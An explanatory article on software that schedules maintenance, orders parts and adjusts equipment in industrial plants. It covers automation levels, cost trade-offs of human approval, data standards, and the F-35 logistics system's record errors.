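# Automated Maintenance, Supply-Chain and Control Decisions in the Industrial Internet

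## Which machines decide, and what they decide

The industrial internet consists of industrial equipment connected by networks to software that analyses the equipment's data and acts on it. It includes pumps, compressors, production lines and warehouses, as well as the programs that monitor them, plan their repair and buy their parts. Much of the traffic is machine-to-machine communication, in which devices or programs exchange data or commands with no person relaying them. For example, a temperature probe may report to a controller every second. A stock-keeping program can also send an order to a supplier's computer if both follow a common communication standard.

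Telecommunications firms began using the term "machine-to-machine" around 2000 for meters, vending machines and vehicles that sent data over mobile networks. General Electric popularised "industrial internet" in 2012, when it was connecting jet engines, turbines and locomotives to analytical software. German industry and government had launched a similar programme, Industrie 4.0, a year earlier, and German surveys still use that name.

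Controllers have opened valves and stopped motors without human approval for decades. Software can now also schedule repairs, order parts, deal with suppliers' systems and change how running equipment operates, sometimes without a person approving the step. Here, "decides" means only that the software selects one of several actions and that the action follows unless someone stops it. When a program only recommends an action, the person who reads the recommendation decides. Engineers use scales called levels of automation to grade the arrangements between these two.

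### One bearing, from sensor to delivery

Take a chemical plant with 1,000 cooling-water pumps. In one of them a small pit has formed in a bearing, the ring of steel balls that holds the turning shaft in place. Whenever a ball rolls over the pit the housing shakes a little, and a sensor bolted to the housing measures the shaking. Suppose that a healthy pump of this type vibrates at about 2 millimetres per second. This one has reached 5. (The plant is imaginary and all its figures are illustrative.)

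These decisions involve equipment throughout the company. Engineers usually place it on the Purdue model, a map of industrial networks in six levels. A laboratory at Purdue University developed the model in the 1990s, according to the network-equipment maker Cisco. Levels 0 to 3 hold operational technology, the hardware and software that monitor and control physical processes. Levels 4 and 5 hold ordinary business computing. In their joint guidance on AI in operational technology, the American and Australian cyber-security agencies, CISA and ASD's ACSC, describe the model as still widely accepted.

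| Level | Typical equipment | What happens to the bearing's case |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors, actuators | The sensor measures 5 mm/s |
| 1: local controllers | Programmable controllers | The controller compares the reading with its alarm limit and raises a warning |
| 2: local supervisory | Supervisory control systems, operators' screens | The warning appears in the control room; the same system sets the pump's speed |
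| 3: site-wide supervisory | Historians (databases of past readings), production management systems | Software diagnoses a damaged bearing with about 30 days left |
| 4: site business network | Maintenance database | The diagnosis becomes a work order |
| 5: enterprise network | Business planning system | The system checks stock, orders a bearing and later records its delivery |

The last two rows involve some judgement, because CISA and ASD's ACSC treat levels 4 and 5 together and name neither maintenance databases nor business planning systems. SANS Institute's *The Purdue Model and Best Practices for Secure ICS Architectures* separates the two levels, with the business users of a single site at level 4 and corporate services, usually in a corporate data centre, at level 5. A maintenance database for one plant would then belong at level 4 and a planning system for the whole company at level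 5, though companies differ in where they run them. The supplier's order system and the carrier's tracking have no level because they belong to other firms. Messages to them leave from the business side, since SANS Institute advises against direct internet access below level 4.

A work order is the record that authorises a maintenance job and lists the task, parts, crew and time. Suppose this one schedules the job for day 20, well within the estimated 30 days. The store has no bearing of the right size, so the planning system orders one. The supplier promises delivery in 12 days, which leaves eight days of slack.

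On day 5, hot weather increases the plant's need for cooling, and the supervisory control system speeds up the pump and its neighbours. By the standard rating formula for ball bearings, life in revolutions falls with the cube of the load, so 10% more load removes about a quarter of the life (1/1.1³ ≈ 0.75). That cuts the remaining 25 days to roughly 19 and moves the expected failure from day 30 to day 24. The formula applies to sound bearings, and a pitted one may do worse. The repair on day 20 still fits, but the schedule no longer has room for a delivery delay of a couple of weeks. Nobody will know this unless the speed change at level 2 reaches the diagnostic software at level 3 and the revised estimate reaches the work order at level 4. Otherwise, the pump can fail before its repair even if each system works as designed.

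### Five ways to handle the same reading

"Software" has so far stood for several quite different things, and they would treat a reading of 5 mm/s differently.

A fixed rule compares the reading with a number that an engineer chose. It might warn the operator when vibration stays above 4.5 mm/s for ten seconds, and stop the motor when it goes above 7. The same input always gives the same output, and a colleague can check the rule by reading it. CISA and ASD's ACSC include in this group one class of safety systems (separate equipment that brings a process to a safe state when it reaches a dangerous limit) and the "ladder logic" routines that run on industrial controllers. Fixed rules are crude, because a sustained reading of 5 sets off the same warning whether the cause is a pitted bearing, a loose bolt or a half-closed valve.

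Engineers train a predictive model on vibration, temperature and load records from many pumps, along with fitters' notes on what they found when they opened them. Given a new reading, the model might estimate an 85% chance of bearing damage and a remaining useful life of 30 days, meaning the operating time left before the part fails or must be replaced. Predictive maintenance is the practice of repairing equipment based on such estimates instead of at fixed intervals or after failure. A person or another program must still decide whether and how to act on the estimate. The model also becomes less accurate when conditions differ from those in its training data. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that changes to a production process can have this effect, and a summer of unusually heavy pumping would be such a change.

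An optimiser searches the permitted plans for the one that scores best on a stated objective, usually cost. Say a rushed repair tomorrow costs €3,000, a repair during the planned stoppage on day 20 costs €2,000, and a breakdown costs €15,000. If *p* is the probability of a breakdown before day 20, the expected cost of waiting is

(1 − *p*) × 2,000 + *p* × 15,000 = 2,000 + 13,000*p*.

Waiting is cheaper as long as *p* stays below 1/13, or about 7.7%. At 5% the optimiser leaves the job on day 20, and at 10% it moves the job to tomorrow. The decision therefore depends on how *p* was estimated. If the predictive model is overconfident, or if somebody left the cost of lost production out of the €15,000, the optimiser will return a plan that is optimal only for the incorrect figures.

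Reinforcement learning produces a controller by trial and error, usually in a simulator. At each step the controller receives measurements, adjusts controls such as pump speeds, and gets a numerical reward. Training adjusts the controller until the total reward over time is high. Such a controller might respond to a vibration reading of 5 mm/s by slowing the worn pump and letting neighbouring pumps carry the flow, even though nobody wrote a rule for this. It will do so only if vibration is among its measurements and wear lowers its reward. If the engineers rewarded only steady water temperature and low energy use, the controller might instead run the worn pump harder because that pump happens to be efficient.

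The fifth kind, the language-model agent, works through text. A large language model, the technology behind chatbots, chooses actions towards a goal, and the agent carries them out through other systems. Given the warning and an instruction to keep the pumps running, it could look up the pump's repair history, find the bearing number in the manual, draft the work order, query the stock and write to the supplier. It can also use a fitter's note that this pump always rattles after a restart, which the fixed rule could not. However, CISA and ASD's ACSC point out that developers usually build randomness into a language model's output. The same reading may therefore lead to different actions on different days. The model can also fabricate plausible information, such as a part number that does not exist. The agencies conclude that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety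 decisions" in operational technology.

They also report that predictive models typically run at levels 0 to 3 and language models at levels 4 and 5, possibly on data exported from the plant. Vendors have begun to use language models at the lower levels too. At the 2026 industrial fair in Hannover, the market research firm IoT Analytics (2026) saw the automation company Beckhoff use language models to turn typed commands into machine movements, and a brewery demonstration in which a language model triggered small adjustments to running equipment.

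A plant can combine these five kinds of system. A language-model agent may call an optimiser that uses a probability from a predictive model, while a fixed rule in the pump's controller can still stop the motor whatever the others return. Saying that "AI" handles a plant's maintenance therefore leaves unclear which system made which decision.

### How far practice had gone in 2026

The most quoted evidence that agents have arrived in industry comes from the same fair. IoT Analytics had twelve analysts there and counted 29 industrial agent products. Customers could already buy about 21 of them (72%), and the rest were pilots or proofs of concept. Maintenance and troubleshooting was the leading use. A year earlier, the firm had found that demonstrations of agents at Hannover mostly amounted to simple automation.

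Most agents worked within one defined workflow, and IoT Analytics rated them strongest at making recommendations, handling exceptions and supervised execution. Under supervision, software acts without approval while a person watches and can intervene; approval means that a person consents before a particular action happens. The maintenance-software company IFS Ultimo showed an agent that acts without approval at another 2026 fair, in Dortmund. It scans a technician's routine report for signs of a safety incident and, if it finds any, files a separate incident record. A mistake there would be less serious than one in ordering parts for 1,000 pumps, because someone would spend a few minutes reading an unnecessary record, or an incident would go unrecorded that the technician could still have reported.

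All of this comes from a market analyst's count of what vendors offered, which doesn't show how many customers, if any, each product has. IoT Analytics also sells research on the market it describes as entering an "agentic" era, which is a reason to look for figures from users.

The American industry association Manufacturers Alliance surveyed 100 operations leaders in early 2026 for *The Great Acceleration* (2026). About 6% had agents in live production, 32% had active pilots, and 39% were still working out which workflows might suit. The 6% figure is imprecise because the sample is small. Even with a perfectly random sample, the true share could be anywhere between about 2% and 13%. The order of the three figures is more reliable than their size, and far more companies were trying agents than relying on them.

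*The state of AI in 2026*, a larger survey by the consultants Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026), found a similar pattern. Of the 1,719 people who responded in May and June, only 3% reported that their organisations were scaling agents in manufacturing and 5% in supply chains and inventory, against 12% in IT departments. The sample includes banks, insurers and hospitals, which have no factories, so the rate among manufacturers is probably higher than 3%. Lack of access to the technology does not explain the gap, since 40% of organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue were scaling agents, but they had started in other parts of the business.

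Other forms of AI are far more common on the factory floor. Bitkom's *Industrie 4.0* (2026), a telephone survey by the German digital industry's trade association, covered 555 industrial companies with at least 100 employees in February and March. Of these, 40% used AI in production and another 38% planned to, while 45% had platforms that connect their equipment and collect its data. Only 6% used what Bitkom calls physical AI, which enables machines or robots to carry out physical tasks by themselves. Bitkom's *Industrie 4.0* (2025) put AI use in production at 42%, but the difference is within the margin of error, which Rückert (2026), in *Industrie 4.0*, gives as four percentage points either way. Germany may also be ahead of its neighbours. The OECD, which interviewed European companies and business associations up to April 2025, called the sector's adoption of AI "modest and highly fragmented".

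These consultants and trade associations have clients or members to serve, so they are not quite disinterested. The US Census Bureau has no such stake, but its main question is the least specific. Its *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) put the share of American businesses using AI at 19.8% in early May. Until November 2025 the bureau asked about AI "in producing goods or services"; since then it has asked about any business function. A pump manufacturer now counts as a user if its sales office drafts advertisements with a chatbot, so comparing figures from before and after the change is misleading.

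A supplement to the same survey is more useful because it covers which parts of the business use AI. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports that 52% of the businesses that use AI had it in sales and marketing and 41% in IT. Production, distribution and sourcing were among the functions least likely to have it. About 117,000 businesses responded, roughly 10% of those asked. If keen users of AI were more likely to reply, the true rates are lower.

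Of the steps in the bearing's case, American businesses thus use AI least for running the pump, buying the part and moving it. The published shares also do not separate agents that act alone from agents that wait for approval, so they do not show how many plants had let software order a bearing by itself. In a typical plant of 2026, a fixed alarm limit, perhaps backed by a predictive model, would probably have caught the worn bearing, and a maintenance planner would have written the work order.

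## Choosing which decisions to hand over

Plant managers who want software to take over some of the maintenance planner's work must first specify which tasks. "Handling the bearing" could mean anything from collecting readings to booking the crew, and a mistake in one task may do far more harm than a mistake in another.

### Four stages, set separately

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides such work into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Designers can automate each stage to a different degree, from fully manual to fully automatic. For the worn pump, sensors could gather the readings, a predictive model could analyse them, a human planner could choose the repair date, and the maintenance database could then book the crew. The choice of date would be manual,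 and the other three stages would be almost fully automatic.

Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published a ten-level scale in 1978 that runs from manual to automatic control. The middle levels are the useful ones for a plant. At level 4 the computer suggests one action, and at level 5 it carries out the suggestion if a person approves. At level 6 it acts unless a person vetoes the action within a set time, and at level 7 it acts and then reports what it did.

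The effects of automation depend on which stage a plant automates. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* reports an experiment in which people did a control task with different parts of it automated. Performance improved most when the computer carried out the actions, but only while it worked properly. When it failed, people who had not been carrying out the actions themselves were worse at recovering. Automating the choice of action reduced people's workload and made them more aware of the situation, but barely improved performance. Performance was significantly worse when person and computer drew up the options jointly than when either did so alone.

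Jamieson and Skraaning question how well such findings apply to real plants. They agree with the researcher David Kaber that models based on human information processing may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, and they want researchers to move from artificial tasks to real operating environments. The four stages are still a good way to specify what the software will do, but they are less useful for predicting how well operators will perform with it.

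### What a single number hides

Industry has mostly preferred to describe a whole system with one number. *Autonomous systems* (Gamer and Isaksson, 2018), an opinion piece from the automation company ABB, adapted the levels used for self-driving cars to ships, mines and plants. *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (Trumpler, Furlan de Assis and colleagues, 2026) used five levels for supply chains, based on the user's role.

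| Level | Industrial plants (Gamer and Isaksson) | Supply chains (Trumpler and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No autonomy, though simple automation may be extensive | Not used |
| 1 | Software supports a person's decisions | The user drives all decisions and plans |
| 2 | Software takes control for limited periods when an operator asks | User and agent plan and act together |
| 3 | Software takes control in certain situations; people confirm its solutions or step in | The agent leads and consults the user |
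| 4 | Software has full control in certain situations; people at most supervise | The user approves risky or pre-specified actions |
| 5 | Software has full control in all situations; people may be absent | The user only watches |

The level numbers on the two scales do not match. A purchasing agent that needs a signature for large orders is at level 4 on the supply-chain scale but nearer to level 3 on the plant scale. Gamer and Isaksson draw their main dividing line between levels 2 and 3, because above it people have a passive role at most. But their level 3 includes both a person who confirms each solution and a person who steps in after an alarm, who would catch quite different mistakes. ZVEI's *Artificial Intelligence in Industrial Automation* (2021), a white paper from the German electrical industry's association, reproduces a version of the scale with the same ambiguity.

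A plant's level can also change during the day. Wiese's *The road from automation to autonomous systems* places the start-up phase at level 0 because operators control everything while they configure the process. A plant advertised as level 3 may therefore depend entirely on its operators during some of its most demanding hours.

Trumpler and colleagues object that fixed levels are coarse and depend on the assessor's judgement. They separate authority, meaning which decisions an agent may make, from autonomy, meaning how independently it makes them in practice. They then measure autonomy from a log of tasks. If an agent performs *N* tasks, of which it created *N*ᵢ itself and consulted someone about *N*꜀, its score is

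*w*₁ × *N*ᵢ/*N* + *w*₂ × (1 − *N*꜀/*N*),

where the weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ add up to 1. Take equal weights and an ordering agent that created six of its ten tasks and consulted the planner about two. It scores 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.7. An agent that created all ten tasks and consulted about six also scores 0.7, although the planner sees three times as many of its decisions. The score can show that an agent's habits are drifting. It cannot show whether the agent consulted anyone about the €20,000 order or only about the box of gloves.

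Trumpler and colleagues tried the score in 240 simulated runs of the beer game, a classic exercise in which a factory, distributor, wholesaler and retailer order stock from one another. A language model played each firm, and the team varied one firm's instructions at a time to encourage more or less independence. Higher scores went with lower costs for the distributor and higher costs for the retailer, while the results for the other two firms were too noisy to show a pattern. The team suggests that firms near the customer may benefit from closer human oversight. Their experiment could not test this, because the simulated "user" was a function that approved every request. Consulting it could not have corrected a bad order, so the differences must have come from the instructions or from chance.

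### Five tests for each decision

It is therefore better to assess decisions one at a time. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) lists features of a task that should affect how a person or an AI agent delegates it. Three of them apply to the pump: how serious a failure would be, whether anyone can undo the result, and how easily someone can verify it. The paper classes sending an external email as irreversible and drafting one as reversible. By the same reasoning, letting software prepare an order for a bearing is much less risky than letting it send one.

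The time available is a fourth test, since a person cannot approve something that must happen within a second. The fifth is whether a person would in fact decide better. *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, a paper in NASA's technical archive, gives a rule for detecting faults: choose whichever has the lower expected cost, given how often each misses a fault or raises a false alarm (a warning of a fault that is not there). If a fault is present with probability *p*, the expected cost of mistakes is

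*p* × (miss rate) × (cost of a miss) + (1 − *p*) × (false-alarm rate) × (cost of a false alarm).

Suppose missing a damaged bearing costs €13,000 more than a planned repair, and opening a healthy pump costs €500. The software misses 5% of damaged bearings and raises false alarms on 4% of healthy ones. A fitter with a hand-held meter misses 20% but raises false alarms on only 1%. If one pump in 50 is damaged, the software's mistakes cost about €33 per pump and the fitter's about €57. If only one in 200 is damaged, the same error rates lead to costs of about €23 and €18, so the fitter is the better choice. When faults are rarer, false alarms make up more of the cost, and the fitter raises fewer of them.

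| Decision | Harm from an error | Can anyone undo it? | Time available | Would someone notice? | Would a person do better? | Reasonable arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect the pump | An hour's work, or a missed fault | Yes, if the fault is still small | Days | A wasted visit, yes; a missed fault, late | Seldom | Software sends the fitter |
| Order the part | Wrong part, lost days | Usually, until dispatch | Days | On delivery | For unusual parts | Software orders up to a spending limit; approval above it |
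| Set the repair date | Up to €15,000 if too late | Until the pump fails | Days | Perhaps only at the breakdown | Often, knowing production plans | Software proposes; the planner approves |
| Change the load | Faster wear, too little cooling | The speed, yes; the wear, no | Seconds to minutes | Temperature soon, wear slowly | Only for unusual changes | Conventional controller within hard limits; approval for larger changes that AI proposes |
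| Stop in an emergency | Injury, or lost production | A needless stop, yes; an injury, no | A second or less | A missed stop, too late | Too slow to be the only protection | Fixed rule in a separate safety system |

A hard limit is a bound on an action, enforced by something other than the software that makes the decision. The arrangements in the last column are judgements, and operators of a plant with spare pumps or a nervous supplier might choose differently.

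The decision to trigger an emergency stop does badly on most of the tests, yet a machine should make it. *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary* (2026) helps to explain why by listing conditions that rule out an AI agent however many points favour it. They include irreversible or high-stakes actions, results that nobody can verify, and a fixed workflow that already does the job adequately. These conditions don't rule out a fixed rule that stops the motor above 7 millimetres per second, because such a rule is not an agent.

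### What a human check is worth

For decisions that leave time for a check, a plant can compare its cost with the errors it prevents. Suppose that the software errs in 2% of cases. A human check costs €15 in working time and another €60 in delay, and it lowers the share of wrong decisions from 2% to 0.5%. If an error costs €2,000, the average costs per decision are:

- acting alone: 0.02 × 2,000 = €40
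- checking first: 15 + 60 + 0.005 × 2,000 = €85

If an error costs €20,000, acting alone costs €400 and checking costs €175. The two cost the same when the check prevents as much loss as it causes, so 0.015 × *C* = 75 and *C* = €5,000. If an error costs less than that, the plant loses money by checking.

Most of the cost of the check comes from delay, which varies by decision. The bearing order had eight days of slack, so a planner could check it the next morning without holding anything up. Without a delay cost, the check saves money once an error costs more than €1,000. The savings also depend on how well people check. If they let errors through in 1.5% of cases instead of 0.5%, checking the €20,000 case costs €375, only slightly less than acting alone.

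Average cost is a poor guide to the risk of rare disasters. An error that costs €2,000 and happens once in 50 decisions costs €40 per decision on average, and so does an error that costs €40 million and happens once in a million decisions. A company that can absorb regular €2,000 losses might not survive the €40 million one. The company also cannot easily confirm that the rate is one in a million. After 10,000 decisions without a disaster, the rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000, at the usual 95% confidence, so the average cost could be anywhere from almost nothing to €12,000 per decision. If the disaster would injure people, estimating its cost does not settle whether the plant may take the risk.

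The sum also treats each error as a separate event. If the software makes independent decisions about 1,000 pumps, an error rate of 2% produces about 20 errors and very rarely more than 35. If an update instead carries a 2% risk of making the software misread every sensor, the expected number of errors is still 20, but the actual number is either zero or 1,000. At €2,000 each, 1,000 errors would cost €2 million. The actual cost would be higher, because a plant that loses all its cooling pumps at once has to shut down. A shared error is easier to find, though. A planner who checks ten of the 1,000 decisions will probably catch it in time if the software has to wait for that check before acting on the rest.

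*Assured autonomy* (2025) describes how locally sensible actions can make a whole supply chain unstable when there are delays and uncertainty. If a supplier announces late deliveries, each pump's software might reasonably order a spare bearing early, but a thousand such orders would empty the supplier's warehouse and delay deliveries further. Assessing each order separately would not reveal this problem, which is why *Assured autonomy* calls for stress tests of the whole chain in simulation.

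### The official advice of December 2025

CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) is joint advice from nine agencies in seven countries to the owners of critical infrastructure. It was published on 3 December 2025, and guidance on AI agents followed in May 2026.

CISA and ASD's ACSC want owners to ask first whether an established tool would meet the need, comparing security, performance, complexity, cost and the effect on safety. Their example is an imaginary company that wants 30 days' warning of generator failures. Before choosing the technology, the company sensibly sets targets of 25% less downtime, 15% lower maintenance costs and a 10% improvement in overall equipment effectiveness. But the only risk listed in the example is that staff might replace equipment too early, and a missed failure would often cost more.

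The agencies advise owners to limit AI's active control of running equipment without a person involved, because problems can escalate before operators notice them. Where AI does change control logic, safety thresholds or readings from other sensors should trigger human intervention. The agencies also cite slow response as a reason for the limit. Adding a person would make the response slower still, so for the pump the advice is best read as leaving fast adjustments to a conventional controller and having AI propose slower changes that an operator has time to consider.

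Every AI-enabled process also needs a fallback, a simpler automated system or manual procedure that takes over when the software can't be relied on to make the decision. Owners should set in advance the performance and safety thresholds that trigger the fallback. They should keep staff in practice, since people who rely on AI may lose the skill to run the equipment by hand. The agencies advise against letting language models make safety decisions, which rules out using them for the emergency stop or for any load change that safety depends on.

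The guidance leaves the thresholds to each owner, so owners have to work out from their own costs and error rates whether, for example, a €3,000 order needs a signature.

### When waiting does the harm

People who build autonomous equipment reply that keeping a person involved can also be dangerous. In *Autonomous systems*, a follow-up to their 2018 article, Isaksson and Gamer point to a robot that places explosives in an underground mine, a dangerous job for people. They also cite skill shortages and remote sites, where without automation there may be only an overworked operator or no operator at all. Both work for ABB, which sells such systems, but the danger to miners is real regardless.

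Isaksson and Gamer's most concrete example from a process plant is the "one button start-up" that ABB built for the Aasta Hansteen gas field, 300 km off the Norwegian coast. It saves about 5,000 operator clicks and up to 10 hours per start-up. If operators made one slip in every 1,000 clicks (an invented rate), it would also prevent five slips per start-up. They say the key was to automate what supplier and customer had learned over many years of running such platforms. The example therefore strongly supports automating a well-understood procedure, but gives much weaker support for letting an AI agent use its own discretion.

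People still choose the alarm limits, enter the cost of a breakdown and record what they found inside a pump, and their mistakes will affect every decision the software bases on those inputs. Data Centre Solutions' *A Journey Toward Autonomous Operations* therefore overstates the benefit when it predicts that more integrated automation "will eliminate human error".

The argument about delay is harder to dismiss. Suppose the bearing is deteriorating quickly and each day of waiting adds one percentage point to the chance of a breakdown. A breakdown costs €12,000 more than a rushed repair, so each day spent waiting for a signature costs €120 on average. That is three times the €40 the software's errors cost in the cheaper example above.

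A plant can reduce this cost by deciding beforehand what the software does if nobody answers. For the repair date, it could use level 6 of Sheridan and Verplank's scale, so that the software books the earlier repair unless the planner objects within 24 hours. The software should hold an order above the spending limit until someone approves it, because the supplier may refuse to take the part back.

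## Giving machines sound records and limited permissions

A spending limit or a 24-hour period for a planner to object protects the plant only if the software has correct data about the correct pump. A fitter who is told that a pump is shaking can go and look at it, but a program acts on whatever the message contains, so the message must include everything the program needs.

### What one message has to contain

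Suppose the pump with the pitted bearing is number P-417. The diagnostic software can use a sensor reading of "5" from this pump only if the record also includes what the number measures, where and when the sensor measured it, and how reliable it is.

| Part of the message | For the worn pump | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Asset identity | P-417, bearing at the motor end | The fitter opens a healthy pump |
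| Quantity | Vibration velocity, root mean square | The software compares an average with a limit meant for peaks |
| Value and unit | 5.0 mm/s | The software takes inches for millimetres |
| Time of measurement | Day 0, 14:05:20 UTC | Last week's reading passes for today's |
| Quality flag | Good | A failing sensor sets off a repair |
| Sender's identity | Digital certificate of the device that sent it | Anyone on the network can report a fault, or hide one |

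Mistakes over quantity and unit are hard to spot because the wrong number looks ordinary. Some instruments report vibration as a root mean square, a kind of average, and others report the peak. For a smooth, regular vibration the peak is √2 times the root mean square, so 5 mm/s on the first kind of instrument is about 7.1 mm/s on the second. A rule that stops the motor above 7 mm/s would leave P-417 running on the first figure and stop it on the second. An American sensor might report the same vibration as 0.2 inches per second. Software that reads this as millimetres per second will rate P-417 as vibrating a tenth as much as a healthy pump.

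The timestamp in each message must show when the sensor took the reading. After a network fault, the device that collects readings may send several hours' worth at once, and a program that relies on arrival time would treat them all as current.

### What the standards supply

OPC UA comes closest of any standard to covering the whole list. The OPC Foundation, an industry body, publishes it for exchanging data between controllers and other software. Each value can come with a status code (good, uncertain or bad) and the time of measurement. Engineers can also describe P-417 as an object with named measurements, normal ranges and units. Programs identify themselves to each other with certificates and can sign and encrypt their messages, but a plant can switch these protections off.

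MQTT is much simpler. Two engineers designed it in 1999 to monitor oil pipelines over expensive satellite links. A sensor publishes its message under a topic, such as "cooling/P-417/vibration", and a central program called a broker passes it to every subscriber. MQTT doesn't specify what the message contains, so it could be a complete record or just the number 5. The "quality of service" setting controls how hard the system tries to deliver a message, not the quality of the measurement. A broker can also keep the last message on a topic for new subscribers. If the sensor failed a week ago and its messages had no timestamps, a new subscriber would mistake the last healthy reading for the pump's current state. Sparkplug, an additional specification, addresses much of this by defining a message format with timestamps and data types.

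The Asset Administration Shell, which came out of the Industrie 4.0 programme, is a standard digital description of a piece of equipment. It holds the nameplate, technical data and manuals in separate sections, and its entries can point to definitions in a shared dictionary. The pump maker's "bore" and the plant's "inner diameter" can then share one definition, which helps software order a bearing that fits. Live readings usually still arrive by OPC UA or MQTT.

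Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released the Model Context Protocol in 2024 to connect language models to outside tools and data. A server offers the agent a list of tools, each with a name, a plain-language description and the inputs it accepts. An agent could find a tool for reading vibration and call it to get a reading for P-417. The protocol standardises the call, but the tool's developer decides whether the reading comes with a unit, a time or a quality flag.

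A reading may pass through all of these on its way to an agent, and each conversion can lose information. If the program that copies readings from OPC UA to MQTT forwards only the value, it drops the quality flag. An agent that receives a 5.0 then can't tell whether it is a genuine reading or came from a sensor with a broken cable.

### Correct in form, wrong in fact

Suppose fitters accidentally swapped the sensors of P-417 and P-418 during a repair. Every message would still have a valid identity, the right unit, a fresh timestamp, a "good" flag and a genuine certificate, but the software would send the fitter to the wrong pump. The quality flag usually reflects the device's own diagnostics, which may detect a broken cable but can't detect that the sensor is bolted to a different machine. A digital signature proves which device sent the message and that nobody altered it on the way, but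 it doesn't prove that the reading is true.

Software can catch some of these errors by comparing sources that don't depend on each other. If operators stop P-417 and the vibration recorded for it continues, the sensor or the record is wrong. Part numbers, installation dates and running hours are harder to check this way. A wrong bearing number in a pump's file, for example, doesn't affect how the pump runs, so nobody may notice it until a fitter opens the box with the new bearing. The plant therefore has to check a sample by hand. If staff inspect 100 randomly chosen pumps and find five with wrong records, the true share among all 1,000 is probably between 2% and 11%.

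Even low error rates cause trouble when a rule requires every record to be right. If a job depends on ten records, and each has an independent 99% chance of being correct, all ten will be correct about 90% of the time (0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.904). A system that refused to release any pump with a record error would therefore hold up about 96 of every 1,000 pumps.

### How missing records grounded sound aircraft

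The American military had a rule like this for the F-35 fighter. Lockheed Martin built the Autonomic Logistics Information System, or ALIS, to link aircraft health, maintenance, parts supply and mission planning. *F-35 Sustainment* (Maurer, 2020), testimony to Congress from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes, gives the best account of what went wrong. GAO had visited five of the ten American F-35 locations.

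Certain parts of an F-35 have an electronic record of their history and remaining life in hours. Before a flight, the aircraft has to be electronically "complete", meaning ALIS holds the record of every such part installed. Users at all five locations told GAO that records were often incorrect, corrupt or missing. ALIS then signalled that the aircraft should stay on the ground, often when maintainers knew the parts were sound and correctly fitted. These false alarms came from applying a rule to bad records, rather than from misjudging a part's condition, as a prediction model might.

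At one location, users reported up to 400 record problems a week during a six-month period in 2019. One location reported that ALIS problems grounded aircraft for 16,221 hours between October 2018 and September 2019, or 2% of possible flight hours. That is equivalent to nearly two aircraft sitting idle for a full year. A second location counted 3,264 hours, or 0.5%, in fiscal 2018. No other location tracked these hours. Maurer does not identify the sites, so the 400 problems and the 16,221 hours may come from different places, and neither figure can safely be used to estimate the effect on the whole fleet.

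Both counts of lost hours are also too low, because commanders sometimes flew the aircraft despite record problems. The users with up to 400 problems a week said it was common to fly with more than 20 wrong or missing records. One commander normally required maintainers to resolve data problems before a flight, but would not wait for them in wartime.

The rule had some justification, since a missing record could conceal a part that had passed the end of its life, and catching such parts might be worth losing 2% of flight hours. But the rule protects against this only if people obey it. ALIS issued a grounding signal for sound parts with missing records, so squadrons had to work out whether an aircraft was unsafe or merely undocumented. Users warned that people who kept overriding the signal might one day override it when an aircraft was unsafe.

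The squadrons responded by keeping their own records. Staff at one location estimated that they spent 5,000 to 10,000 hours a year tracking information by hand that ALIS should have captured automatically, or roughly three to five full-time jobs. They recorded some of it in Excel spreadsheets, where users said they could overlook something critical. Maintainers did this clerical work in time they would otherwise have spent repairing aircraft.

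The Department of Defense (DOD) was slow to see the scale of this, partly because it recorded groundings caused by ALIS as supply or maintenance problems. The department had also never defined how well the system ought to perform. Testers compared each new version with the last, on measures such as how quickly screens loaded, so a version could be rated "better" and still be bad. A chemical plant can easily avoid misclassifying its stoppages by recording "stopped by a data error" separately from "stopped by a worn part" and "stopped for lack of a part". It can also have the software report a missing record as a missing record, with a named person to correct it and a deadline after which the pump must stop.

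### The replacement in 2026

In 2020 the department announced a successor, the Operational Data Integrated Network (ODIN). GAO had first asked for performance measures in September 2014 and received evidence of them in April 2026. According to the status notes on GAO's *Weapon System Sustainment* (2020), ODIN now has targets based on users' needs, such as how quickly they can complete certain maintenance tasks, and a process for measuring its effect on the fleet. This is progress on measurement, but it doesn't yet show that the records are more accurate.

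The sources are less clear about how far ODIN has replaced ALIS. One GAO note describes ALIS as already renamed ODIN, while another places the renaming after the upgrade is complete. *F-35 Lightning II*, the report on fiscal 2025 by the Pentagon's testing office (DOT&E), treats ALIS as still in use and ODIN as the system replacing it. It also advises the programme to verify security fixes in ALIS before moving ALIS software onto ODIN. ODIN will therefore run at least some of the old software, and any bad records carried over with it will need correcting too.

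Missing part records had grounded sound aircraft, but DOT&E also found a gap in the records that hides faults in aircraft still flying. When a mission system becomes unstable in flight, the pilot may have to reset it. ALIS cannot log these resets automatically and pilots tend to underreport them, so the reliability figures make the aircraft look more stable than it is.

GAO's *F-35 Sustainment* (2026) reports that the share of time in which an F-35 could fly at least one of its missions fell from 67% in fiscal 2021 to 44% in fiscal 2025. GAO points to problems such as a lack of spare parts and heavy reliance on contractors, so the fall is not good evidence for or against ALIS, the aircraft's logistics software.

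### When the false input is deliberate

The F-35's records went wrong by accident. An intruder can create similar errors on purpose and choose the ones that do the most harm.

The FBI's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026) describes attacks on American infrastructure in which intruders interfered with industrial controllers and manipulated what operators saw on their displays, disrupting operations and causing financial losses. At the chemical plant, an operator whose screen shows a steady 2 mm/s has no reason to slow P-417 down, and software that takes its data from the same source would not slow it down either. Readings from a separate source, such as a gauge on the pump, the motor's current, or a safety system with its own sensors, give some protection because the intruder would have to falsify several measurements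 consistently.

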